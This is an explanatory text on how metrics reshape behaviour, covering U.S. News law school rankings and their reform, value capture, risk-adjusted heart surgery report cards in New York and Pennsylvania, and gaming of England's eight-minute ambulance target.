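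The reply is stronger when the task is to choose between goods than when it is to forecast an outcome. Dawes also discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry. That decision can't be checked against a later outcome, as a forecast of grades can, because people can disagree about what a good bullet should do.

The contests also compare ways of combining information that somebody has already collected. That information can include human impressions, and Grove and Meehl list interviewers' ratings among the data a formula can use. So the evidence, if anything, favours scoring lunch and combining the scores with a formula over leaving lunch out of the table. This would also remove the bias that Chang and colleagues found, since a weighted sum treats an 8 the same way whether it began as a number or a bar.

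With equal weights, the daughter would not have to decide exactly how much company matters, though Dawes's results can't show that equal weights are right for her father. On the three original rows, Beechfield averages 7.0 and Ashgrove 6.7. Adding company as a fourth row, with 9 for Ashgrove and 4 for Beechfield, puts Ashgrove ahead, 7.25 to 6.25.

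## University rankings: the case of American law schools

The daughter chose the rows and weights of her own table, but people choosing an American law school have long been able to use one made by a magazine. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked law schools every year since 1990, and from 1992 it gave every accredited school either a numbered place or a position in a broad tier. The schools knew roughly how the formula worked and that applicants, employers and donors would see the results.

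In the early 2000s, many deans and professors could still remember working before law schools were ranked. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed them about what had changed.

### From a poll to a formula

The first U.S. News ranking of law schools, in 1987, was an opinion poll. The magazine wrote to 183 deans, 96 replied, and it listed the 20 schools that appeared most often in their top tens. Since 1990 it has combined opinion surveys with figures about each school. It converts every figure to a standard scale so that it can add test scores to employment rates. It then computes a weighted sum for each school and rescales the totals so that the top school gets 100.

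The weights have changed a lot. The older figures below come from *Fear of Falling*, Sauder and Espeland's (2007) report for the Law School Admission Council, and the current ones come from TaxProf Blog's *Projected 2027-28 U.S. News Law School Rankings Overall* (2026). The bar exam is the test that lawyers must pass to practise.

| What counts | Mid-2000s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 18% | 33% |
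| Bar exam results | 2% | 25% |
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Entrance test scores | 12.5% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 10% | 4% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 2.5% | 1% |
| Spending per student | 11.25% | none |
| Student-faculty ratio | 3% | 5% |
| Library | 0.75% | 2% |

(Sauder and Espeland print 3% for the bar exam, but the older column then adds up to 101%.)

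The official weight of a measure can be a poor guide to how much it separates one school from another. A 1998 study by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton found that the median score of each school's new students on the LSAT, the main entrance test, could explain 90% of the differences in rank, although its official weight was only about an eighth. Much of this is probably because schools that attract high scorers also tend to do well on other measures. Raising the median alone would therefore not have moved a school as far as the 90% suggests.

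Deans objected to what the formula left out as well as what it counted. In 2005, 173 of the 181 deans of accredited schools signed a letter condemning the rankings, and the letter went to everyone who registered for the LSAT. The deans complained that U.S. News didn't measure the quality and accessibility of teachers, faculty scholarship, diversity, the size of first-year classes, alumni networks, student satisfaction or cost.

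Only some of these goods are hard to measure. The students in a first-year class are easy to count, and tuition is already in dollars. U.S. News could have included both, so their absence reflects the magazine's choices rather than a limit on what can be measured. Good teaching is harder to quantify, although a student survey would capture part of it.

### What schools did about their rank

Espeland and Sauder's best-known article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), draws on 136 interviews (*Fear of Falling* counts 140, with people from 70 schools). It explains reactivity through two mechanisms, commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking helps to create the differences it reports.

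A small, random change in a school's figures could start a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the change lowers the school's rank by several places. Fewer strong students apply the following year, the median test score falls, and the school now merits its lower rank by the magazine's own standard.

Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, used data from 1996 to 2003 to examine how a law school's rank affected its applications and enrollment. Their model allowed for lasting differences between schools, so that a famous school's popularity would not count as an effect of its rank. Within the top 50, each place gained brought a school about 19 more applications a year, and raised applications from people with high LSAT scores by 0.13% and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.2%. Applications from these high scorers in turn helped to predict a school's future rank.

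These effects are fairly small. A school that climbed ten places could expect about 190 more applications, but its enrolment rate would rise by only about 2%. Small effects can accumulate, though, if each year's rank influences the next. Some schools may also have really improved, and applicants and U.S. News may both have noticed. This kind of model can't entirely rule that out.

Law firms and law review editors, like applicants, can make rankings self-fulfilling. In a 2004 survey of 221 law firm representatives, 72.1% said that rankings affected how they saw law schools. Students edit many American law reviews, and several editors told Sauder and Espeland that they used the reputation of an author's school to help them judge manuscripts on unfamiliar subjects. A professor at a lower-ranked school might therefore find it harder to publish, which would make it harder for the school to improve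 its reputation.

Commensuration affects what people notice about the schools. In Espeland and Sauder's example, Yale and the University of New Mexico differ by "98". This number doesn't show that New Mexico trains more Native American lawyers than any other law school. The two schools differ partly in purpose, but the magazine's scale makes this look like a difference in how well they do the same thing.

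The common scale also made some law schools look bad simply because they ranked below others. Under the older system of accreditation, the profession considered every accredited school good. Once U.S. News ranked them all, half had to fall below the middle, however good they were, and applicants on internet forums began calling some of them "third-tier toilets".

This put particular pressure on schools that served people whom other schools turned away. The dean of one such "access" school described weighing whether to stop admitting applicants with low test scores, because admitting them hurt the school's rank. Another dean told new students to be proud of being in the bottom quartile, since the school took chances on people and sent its graduates into public service. "If we ever got out of the fourth tier, I would be nervous," the dean said. A few administrators thought that a strong mission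 could protect a school from this pressure if the people overseeing the school supported that mission.

### Where the money went

The most serious harm administrators described was to financial aid. The quickest way to raise a school's median LSAT score was to offer scholarships to applicants with high scores. One administrator described moving money from need-based to merit-based aid to "pump the numbers up". Four admissions deans at a recruitment fair agreed that merit scholarships had almost entirely replaced need-based ones.

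A scholarship budget is limited, like the ten hours in the earlier example, so a dollar that goes to one applicant can't go to another. The formula included financial aid in a spending measure with a weight of 1.5%. But that measure didn't distinguish between aid to poor and rich applicants, and a school that wanted to raise its median test score had to award scholarships based on scores.

Many administrators believed that the test favoured wealthier applicants, who could afford preparation courses. They also said that the emphasis on scores forced them to choose between a higher median score and a more diverse class. These accounts agree, but they are recollections from people who mostly disliked the ranking. We can't tell from them how much need-based aid would have survived without the ranking, since schools could have competed for strong students anyway.

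Schools also spent heavily on their reputations, which then made up 40% of the score. They sent brochures to the deans, professors and lawyers who might fill in the magazine's survey, especially in the weeks before it went out. One dean had inherited a promotional magazine that cost more than $100,000 a year and occupied one employee full time. Another dean's secretary had instructions to throw such mailings away on arrival.

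Few deans thought the brochures did much good, but they were afraid to stop sending them. One blamed a fall into the fourth tier on not having sent any. This waste came only partly from neglecting a good that the rankings didn't measure. Reputation was part of the ranking formula, but a school could climb only by overtaking others, so if every school sent more brochures, they might all end up where they started.

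Sauder and Espeland use "gaming" to mean attempts to improve a school's rank without significantly changing the school. Respondents to the reputation survey had an incentive to game it because they were grading their competitors. One dean said that anybody who failed to give the most obviously outstanding schools the top mark was either being strategic or "an idiot". Schools also put staff time into tracking down graduates who hadn't reported their jobs, since these graduates could lower a school's rank even if they were working. This made the employment figures more accurate without helping more graduates find work.

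### The case for the ranking

Sauder and Espeland looked for supporters of the ranking, but fewer than 5% of the administrators they interviewed thought it had been good for legal education. This near-consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking had made these administrators answerable to outsiders, which gave them a reason to dislike it.

One dean who liked the ranking said it had forced schools to get better at placing their students. Deans could once "pontificate" about how great a programme was, the dean said, but now there were numbers to check. The dean compared the ranking to the car ratings in *Consumer Reports*, which can be wrong in detail and still help buyers.

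Some critics of the U.S. News ranking agreed that it had done some good. One said that U.S. News had made schools ask where their graduates went and why some failed the bar exam, questions they should already have been asking. New deans also found the ranking useful for persuading a reluctant faculty to hire different people.

All of this makes sense if measurement can increase total effort as well as redirect it. A school that starts to help its graduates find work may take some time away from other things, but it may also have been doing too little for them before. The interviews can't show how often this happened or how much need-based aid was lost because of the ranking.

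The ranking could also help applicants who knew no lawyers. Applicants with lawyers in the family could ask them which schools impressed employers, while others could at least buy the magazine. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, argues that "democratizing insider knowledge" was the one thing U.S. News did well. This resembles Porter's argument that public rules treat strangers equally.

The legal scholar Russell Korobkin argued in 1998 that a ranking can help strong students and good employers find each other, even if its measure of quality is arbitrary, as long as both groups use it. A student at a highly ranked school then gets better job offers because other strong students went there too. This argument depends on employers using the rankings, and the administrators disagreed about how much they did. Some said that law firms relied on long-standing relationships and paid no attention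 to whether Michigan was third or sixth.

It is also unclear how much applicants care about rankings. Sauder and Espeland asked 92 prospective students at a recruitment fair to rate the influence of various sources from 1 to 5. The U.S. News rankings scored highest but averaged only 3.22, against 3.01 for other guidebooks and 2.35 for friends. Twenty of the 92 said they had consulted no published material. More recently, two law professors concluded that applicants care little about rank.

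Even if this is true of most applicants, schools still have reason to worry. A few dozen strong applicants who follow the ranking can change the median of a small class, and the dean can't know in advance who they will be. Espeland makes a similar point in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a conversation published by Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021). She says the deans' early resistance failed because they couldn't control where people applied. Applicants had the least power individually, but their choices affected the results that deans had to answer for.

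### Business schools and their rival rankings

Other publishers have ranked law schools, but the administrators all considered *U.S. News* by far the most consequential. Business schools, by contrast, had five or six influential rankings, which used different formulas and often ranked the same school differently. When Sauder and Espeland compared them, *The Wall Street Journal* counted only employers' satisfaction, *Business Week* relied heavily on surveys of students and recruiters, and the *Financial Times* gave the most weight to graduates' salaries.

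The researchers interviewed 30 administrators from 25 business schools. These administrators also described moving resources and gaming the numbers, so competition between rankers didn't remove reactivity. But small changes in rank mattered less to them than to law deans, and they had more control over their schools' reputations. A dean whose school came fifth in one list and fifteenth in another could argue that the first was the better guide. Most described the effects of rankings as somewhat positive and somewhat negative, a much milder verdict than the law deans gave.

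Sauder and Espeland think the number of rankings helps explain the difference, but they acknowledge that business deans may be more comfortable with market measures. The business rankings also covered only the top 25 or 50 schools, so no business school was officially placed in the bottom quarter. The interviews, too, came from elite schools. The milder verdict could therefore reflect which schools were ranked as well as how many rankings there were.

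The rival lists also created work for administrators, some of whom were supplying information to between 20 and 40 publications. But they made it harder to take any one list's weights for granted, because an applicant with two conflicting lists has to ask whether salaries matter more to her than what students thought of the teaching.

### When the ranking becomes the value

A dean who dislikes the ranking but moves scholarship money to improve the school's position resembles the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The dean's incentives have changed, but the dean's values have not. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that applicants, however, may come to want whatever the ranking measures.

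Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases like this, in which a person with rich or half-formed values meets a simplified version of them, often a number supplied by an institution, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. He says "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

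People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. A student who wants to reform immigration law, and knows that a prestigious degree would help, can consult the ranking and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well, because she is using the list to pursue her own goal. Nguyen also describes a less obvious kind of capture, in which people describe their values as they did before but use the metric to apply them. For example, a scholar may sincerely profess a love of truth while judging every article by how often it is cited.

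His main argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People's values serve them better when they adjust those values to their own circumstances. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that we try out goals and learn from whether living by them leaves us engaged or bored.
2. Large institutions need information that means the same thing in many different places. Their metrics therefore have to be narrow and standardised, and they leave little room for individual interpretation.
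3. A captured person adopts such a metric as it stands.
4. That person's values now reflect the institution's needs, and they no longer respond properly to how the person's own life is going.
5. So value capture tends to make people's lives go worse than they would if they had adapted their values to themselves.

Nguyen supports the first premise with his own experience of rock climbing. At first he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and felt miserable and inadequate. When he started looking for elegant climbs instead, and tried to do them gracefully, he came home restored. He argues that law school applicants used to visit and read about schools with different missions, which made them ask what they wanted from a legal career, and that the ranking let them skip that question.

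Nguyen accepts that this loss may sometimes be justified, but he doesn't think better metrics would prevent it, because the features that make a number useful to a large institution also prevent each person from adjusting it. His book *The Score* (2026) applies the same concern to what institutions record. An announcement from the University of Utah's One-U RAI, a responsible AI initiative, gives the example of algorithms that predict student success. If they target graduation rates, they miss growth in curiosity or creativity, and AI systems trained on institutional data are likely to inherit the same gaps.

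One objection is that we also get our values from parents, friends and teachers, so it seems unfair to single out magazines. Nguyen agrees that values come from other people, but says the trouble begins when we can't or don't adapt them. A friend taught him to love jazz, but she would have been disappointed if ten years later he valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

This answers the objection, but it relies heavily on personal experience as a guide. Boredom can mean that a goal doesn't suit us or just that it is difficult. Nguyen acknowledges that people buy step counters to overcome weakness of will. For someone who always finds a reason not to exercise, a number that doesn't change with their mood may be an improvement.

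Another objection is that shared metrics let strangers cooperate. Nguyen also accepts this, and proposes what he calls value federalism, by analogy with countries that set some laws nationally and others at state or local level. He thinks people should pursue carbon targets and vaccination rates together, with a common measure, but that they gain much less from a common measure of fitness or music. He admits that even a group that sets its own goals will lose something. When humanities departments at his university agreed on joint demands, they chose targets for the number and diversity of faculty. Nguyen also wanted new hires to do creative work, but nobody had a measure of it that a changing group of representatives could track for years.

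Choosing a law school is hard to place under value federalism, which assigns some values to each level but doesn't settle which level should take priority when both bear on one decision. If Korobkin is right, a shared list has real value in the job market, and an applicant who ignores it may hurt her job prospects. But she can't learn from the job market whether she would rather defend tenants or write contracts.

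The empirical premise is less secure than the philosophical ones. Nguyen relies on *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's book about the rankings, for the claim that most students seemed to care about rank directly. But a student who cares only about getting a job would also follow the rankings if she thought employers did. In interviews at one highly ranked school in the early 1990s, more than 70% of students gave its rank as one of their top three reasons for attending. Students also said that a main reason they paid attention to rankings was the effect on their job prospects, which looks more like a response to incentives than value capture.

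To separate the effect of rank from that of job prospects, one would need to see what applicants do when one school ranks higher but another offers better job prospects. The data for this may now exist. TaxProf Blog's *2026 Law School 'Revealed Preference' Rankings* (2026) reports that LSD.Law, a website for applicants, has built a ranking from more than 145,000 decisions by people admitted to at least two schools. Those decisions also reflect scholarships, location and personal fit, so one can't tell from the ranking alone why anyone chose as they did.

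### The boycott and the new formula

Some law schools had already refused to send in their data in the early years of the ranking. U.S. News replaced the missing figures with estimates that were almost always low, so schools that refused fell several places. Dental schools organised a successful boycott, but as late as 2021 Espeland saw no sign that anyone would seriously disrupt the law school rankings.

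The following year, Yale announced that it would stop cooperating, and several other leading schools, including Harvard and Columbia, joined it. They said the ranking penalised public-interest work and need-based financial aid. The University of Pennsylvania's law school called the methodology "unnecessarily secretive" and said it conflicted with important parts of the school's mission (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026).

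U.S. News kept ranking the boycotting schools but changed its formula. It cut the weights for reputation and entrance scores and gave much more weight to employment and bar exam results. Schools have to report their employment outcomes to the American Bar Association, which accredits them, so a boycott can no longer keep those figures out of the ranking. In 2026, 157 of the 198 accredited schools answered the magazine's survey, and Penn tied for fourth in the ranking.

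The same year, Yale lost first place for the first time in the ranking's history. According to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026), Stanford ranked first alone, Yale and the University of Chicago tied for second, and Harvard was sixth. Georgetown fell from 14th to 18th, and the law schools at Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places.

A change in the weights can't explain these movements, because Above the Law's *All You Need to Know About the 2025 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2025) gives the same weights for the previous edition. The schools' figures had changed, but a school's teaching is unlikely to have improved by 22 places in a year. Spivey Consulting's *Tier-Ranking Law Schools by Lawyer/Judge Reputational Score* (2026) says ranks have been noticeably less stable since the boycott. In a survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of admissions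 officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige, compared with 51% in 2023 and 62% in 2025.

The new weights directly addressed some of the complaints. Entrance scores count for 5% instead of 12.5%, so schools have less reason to spend scholarship money on raising their median score. Spending per student no longer counts in the formula. The employment measure is closer to what many applicants want from a law degree than the number of library books was.

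Public-interest work benefited too. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), a full-time, long-term fellowship funded by the school can now earn full credit if the job requires a law degree or passing the bar, and further study can also earn full credit. Counting these fellowships removes a penalty on schools that support graduates in poorly paid legal work. It also lets a school with enough money improve its employment figure by funding jobs, whether or not the graduates wanted them.

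In its law school ranking formula, U.S. News sorts graduates' jobs into 45 types but, according to TaxProf Blog, does not publish the weight it gives each type. This may make the rankings harder to game, but it also prevents applicants from checking whether they would weigh the jobs the same way.

Several of the old omissions remain. Madhavi Sunder argues in *U.S. News: Measuring What Matters in Legal Education?* (summarised by TaxProf Blog, 2026) that the ranking still doesn't consistently measure scholarship and teaching on pressing social problems, access for all students, or a commitment to service. Muller (2023) notes in *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability* that affordability data have appeared in law school rankings, yet the current U.S. News formula gives no weight to cost. The formula also gives no weight to New Mexico's contribution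 to the number of Native American lawyers.

Others think the changes made the ranking less useful for its main purpose. Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, points out that large law firms now make offers before students have received their first grades. The firms know little about what a student has learned, so they rely on the school's reputation and the quality of the people it admits. A prestige ranking would help applicants predict these offers, but the new formula gives prestige less weight. Berkeley, for example, is joint fifth for reputation among academics but joint 16th overall, according to TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026). The reputation rank might be more useful to an applicant who wants a job at a large firm, and the overall rank to one who is worried about finding any legal job.

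The new formula leaves most of the problem in place for access schools. Admitting people with low test scores now hurts a school's ranking less directly, but a quarter of the ranking score depends on the bar exam. Students with high LSAT scores tend to get better grades in the first year of law school, so a dean might reasonably expect them to do better on the bar too. Even under the old formula, one dean blamed a school's drop to a lower tier on a single class's poor bar results.

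Suppose a law school has 100 students in each class and 90 of them pass the bar. It then admits 40 more people whom other schools have rejected, and 28 of them pass. The school now produces 118 lawyers instead of 90, but its pass rate falls from 90% to 84%, so a school that cared only about its rank would turn those 40 people away.

One way to reduce this incentive is to compare each school's results with what its students' records would predict. If half of such applicants usually pass, getting 28 of the 40 through would count in the school's favour. TaxProf Blog's *Access Lex Offers a New Ranking System Focused on Law Schools Contributions* (2026) reports that AccessLex, a non-profit that works on legal education, proposed evaluating schools this way in August 2026. The adjustment would protect an access school only if it accounted for everything that made those students less likely to pass.

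## Report cards for heart surgeons

Report cards for heart surgeons included, from the start, an adjustment like the one AccessLex proposed. In 1989 New York's health department began collecting data on every coronary bypass in the state. In a bypass, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery to the heart. The department published each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and began publishing each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were before surgery, since otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked like the worst.

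Death is also an unusually good outcome to measure, because it is easy to count and nobody doubts that it matters. If a report card based on death rates still led doctors to neglect something, it would be hard to blame officials for picking a trivial measure.

### How risk adjustment works

New York counts a death if the patient dies within 30 days of the operation or during the same hospital stay, whichever is longer, as *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes* explains. Statisticians use the records of past patients to build a model that predicts each person's chance of dying from facts such as age and other illnesses. The average of these predictions for a surgeon's patients is the surgeon's expected death rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula for the published figure:

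risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

Suppose 2.5% of bypass patients across the state die. The model predicts that 4% of one surgeon's 200 very ill patients will die, and 3% do, so the surgeon's adjusted rate is 3/4 of 2.5%, or about 1.9%. Another surgeon operates on 200 healthier patients. The model predicts that 1.6% of them will die, and 2% do, so the adjusted rate is 2/1.6 times 2.5%, or about 3.1%. The first surgeon lost more patients but correctly gets the better score.

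The model can use only what is in the records. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that even if every hospital accurately reports which patients have diabetes or heart failure, some cases are more severe or complex than others. Suppose two patients have identical records, and the model gives each a 4% chance of dying. A surgeon who has examined both might put one at 2% and the other at 10%. By accepting the first and declining the second, the surgeon can improve their adjusted rate without operating any better.

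Surgeons have reasons to avoid very ill patients even without this private knowledge. Skill probably makes more difference to the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon who treats only healthier people is harder to tell apart from a good one. Luck also matters because the numbers are small. If a surgeon does 100 operations a year on average patients, one more death can raise the published rate from 2% to 3%. Treating very ill patients makes such swings more likely, and a surgeon may lose more from a year at the bottom of the list than they gain from a year at the top.

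### Counting the patients who had no operation

Most early evaluations of the report cards followed only people who had bypass surgery. Leaving out the other patients can make harmful patient selection look like progress. Suppose a state has 1,000 severely ill heart patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones, and its surgeons do 1,000 operations. Surgery cuts a severely ill patient's risk of dying from 20% to 10%, and a mildly ill patient's from 3% to 2%. After the state publishes death rates, surgeons operate on more mildly ill patients and fewer severely ill ones.

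| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients who have surgery | 500 | 200 |
| Mildly ill patients who have surgery | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among surgical patients | 60 | 36 |
| Death rate among surgical patients | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Deaths among everyone else | 115 | 166 |
| All deaths | 175 | 202 |

The surgeons are no better or worse than before. If the two groups could be told apart in the records, the expected death rate would fall along with the observed one, so the adjusted rate would not change. If they can't, 27 more people die even though the adjusted rate falls by 40%.

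Dranove and colleagues looked for this by following everyone who had a heart attack. Heart attacks are emergencies, and nearly all patients are admitted to the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons can't choose who is in this group. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, on nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients and almost a million bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. They took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared and subtracted the change in other states over the same period. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

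By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Both ranges come from two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to have an effect. All of the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

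Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a cardiologist opens the blocked artery with a small balloon. The rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%, even though the report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of very sick patients.

The report cards did seem to help match patients to hospitals. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in their medical histories, with 2% less variation in past costs and about 5% less in past days in hospital. Teaching hospitals took a larger share of the sickest patients. Among bypass patients, the severity of illness hardly changed at teaching hospitals but fell by nearly a fifth at other hospitals. If teaching hospitals are better on average, as Dranove and colleagues assume, this should have helped the very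 ill patients who still got surgery.

But the overall results were poor. Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%, and health outcomes changed as follows.

| Outcome within a year of a heart attack | Estimated effect of report cards | Average rate in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, all patients | +0.45 points | 33% |
| Return to hospital with heart failure, all patients | +0.5 points | 9.4% |
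| The same, patients in hospital the year before | +2.1 points | |
| The same, other patients | −0.2 points | |
| Another heart attack, patients in hospital the year before | +0.4 points | 5.5% |

The rise in deaths is small enough that chance might explain it, but the rise in heart failure among sicker patients is too large for that. Among people who had bypass surgery, Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, so an evaluation limited to these patients would have made the policy look successful.

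Missed angioplasties can explain at most 1.7 points of the 2.1-point rise in heart failure, and only if every sicker patient who missed one developed heart failure. Dranove and colleagues think that slower treatment and other changes in care, which they couldn't observe, caused the rest. The rise in heart failure persisted when they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, but the rise in spending became too uncertain to distinguish from chance. They also warn that their data cover at most the first four years. After that, weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve.

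### What the doctors said

In 1995 Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it was harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Dranove and colleagues say that these surgeons accepted only healthier candidates, a stronger claim than the survey supports.

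New York later published death rates for angioplasty too. For *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making by physicians*, Narins and colleagues (2005) surveyed the cardiologists who perform it. Of those who replied, 79% said publication had influenced their decisions about whether to treat particular patients, at least "in certain instances", and 83% agreed that some patients who might benefit from angioplasty may not get it because of the reports.

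These doctors, like the law deans, had reason to dislike being graded, and "certain instances" might mean one patient in ten years. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a survey with a more careful question. In that survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on someone with a torn aorta who faced the same risk. The state published outcomes for bypass surgery but not for torn aortas. The question was hypothetical, but because the two risks were equal, ordinary caution can't explain the difference.

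Treatment records support this. Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive angioplasty* (2012) reports that heart attack patients were less likely to have angioplasty in states that published results for the procedure, and that the gap was widest for those at highest risk. But The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* notes that the same research found no difference in overall deaths from heart attacks. Doctors may have been withholding procedures that would not have helped, in which case some of the apparent neglect was good judgement. That explanation is hard to believe for the early bypass report cards, because Dranove and colleagues found that sicker patients did worse after the cards were introduced.

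### Evidence that publication helped

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994), the best-known favourable study, covered all 57,187 bypass patients at the state's 30 heart surgery hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The in-hospital death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. Because the patients' recorded risks had increased, the risk-adjusted rate fell much further, by 41%.

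That increase in risk is hard to reconcile with Dranove and colleagues' finding that bypass patients became healthier. The two studies covered different patients and measured illness differently. Hospitals may also have recorded risk factors more thoroughly once doing so raised the expected death rate, which would explain part of the 41%.

Death rates were also falling in places without report cards. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that Massachusetts, which published nothing, cut its adjusted rate by 42% between 1990 and 1994. New York still did better than the country as a whole. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises a study in which deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who went to another state for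 the operation also fell, from 12.5% to 11.3%, so rejected patients were not leaving in large numbers, though a small group of very sick people could still have had to go.

*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues, 2003) compared death rates among Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999. After adjustment, the odds of dying were a third lower in New York than in regions without reporting or formal improvement programmes, and about a fifth lower in Pennsylvania. Those gaps could have existed before the programmes began. New Jersey provides stronger evidence because it was the only region in the study to start its programme during those years and the only one whose adjusted death rate fell significantly relative to the rest of the country. However, all of these studies counted only people who had surgery.

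Pennsylvania put its report cards online in 1998. *Competition and the impact of online hospital report cards* (2014), by Chou, Deily and colleagues, tested the idea that this would matter most where hospitals had to compete for patients. According to The Incidental Economist, deaths in the more competitive markets fell by roughly 5% to 10%, at an extra cost of about $2,000 per case. Severely ill patients benefited too, and the study found no sign that hospitals had started choosing healthier patients. This is the best evidence that publishing death rates can improve care without driving away the sick. However, the study measured the effect of moving the report cards from paper to the internet, so it would not detect surgeons who had become more selective in 1992 and were still just as selective in 1998.

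Patients made little use of the reports. Jha and Epstein found in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) that people who chose a top-rated hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter, yet good ratings didn't bring more patients. The surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report, which may have saved lives even if no patients read the ratings before choosing.

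If patients weren't choosing by the ratings, something else must have motivated the surgeons. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, separated the effect of Pennsylvania surgeons learning about their own performance from the effect of the report cards on demand. The surgeons' response to the new information was four times as large as their response to profit. This suggests that many wanted to do well, and that a confidential report might have been enough for them.

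*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an experiment in Wisconsin that compared public and confidential reports. Judith Hibbard and colleagues divided hospitals into three groups. They publicised the first group's records of deaths and complications through a website, newspapers and libraries, showed the second group's reports only to the hospitals' managers, and showed the third group's to nobody. The hospitals with public reports made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in either of the other groups. Their managers didn't expect to lose patients, and later data showed that they were right, but managers of hospitals with poor scores worried about their hospitals' reputations.

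The two findings can both be true, because the experiment measured hospitals' efforts and Kolstad measured surgeons' performance. An individual surgeon may care about a bad result that a hospital would ignore until it appeared in the newspaper. But if hospitals improve because they fear embarrassment, it will be hard to keep the improvement while removing the temptation to turn patients away. Bevan and Hamblin argue that any measure people take seriously will probably tempt someone to manipulate it.

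### Eight minutes for an ambulance

Bevan and Hamblin studied a target, adopted by all four countries of the United Kingdom, for ambulances to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Only England included the target in published ratings, which could lead to the head of a failing service losing their job.

In 2000–01, before the ratings, 3 of England's 32 ambulance services met the target, and by 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales and Scotland stayed below 60%, and the Welsh government responded to failure by lowering its target, first to 65% and then to 60%. England's services were not much better funded, and the Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services but performed worse.

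Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors plotted how long each service's ambulances took to arrive, expecting the number of calls to fall gradually as the minutes passed. Some services had a spike at exactly eight minutes and a gap just after it, because staff had "corrected" the times of late arrivals. About a third of services had done this. The inspectors calculated that the largest corrections added no more than 6% to a service's performance, while the improvements had been as large as 20%.

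That 6% covers only altered times. Each service also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the response time. Inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one service, but a national audit in 2006 again found that some services had changed the urgency of a call after the job was over. Most of the improvement was probably real, though nobody knows exactly how much.

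The results for less urgent calls fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher. These calls had no eight-minute target, and the proportion that ambulances reached within eight minutes barely changed. They did have a slower target, but it had little weight in the ratings, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later. Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls in time. This might save more lives overall, but rural patients would wait longer.

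The government had justified the target by estimating that it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients a year. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests, 6% of patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. But the ratings recorded only the time, so whether the patient survived made no difference to whether a crew met the eight-minute target. Bevan and Hamblin wanted the ratings to include how often crews restarted a patient's heart, partly because faster times without more survivors would expose false records.

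### What a surgeon's death rate leaves out

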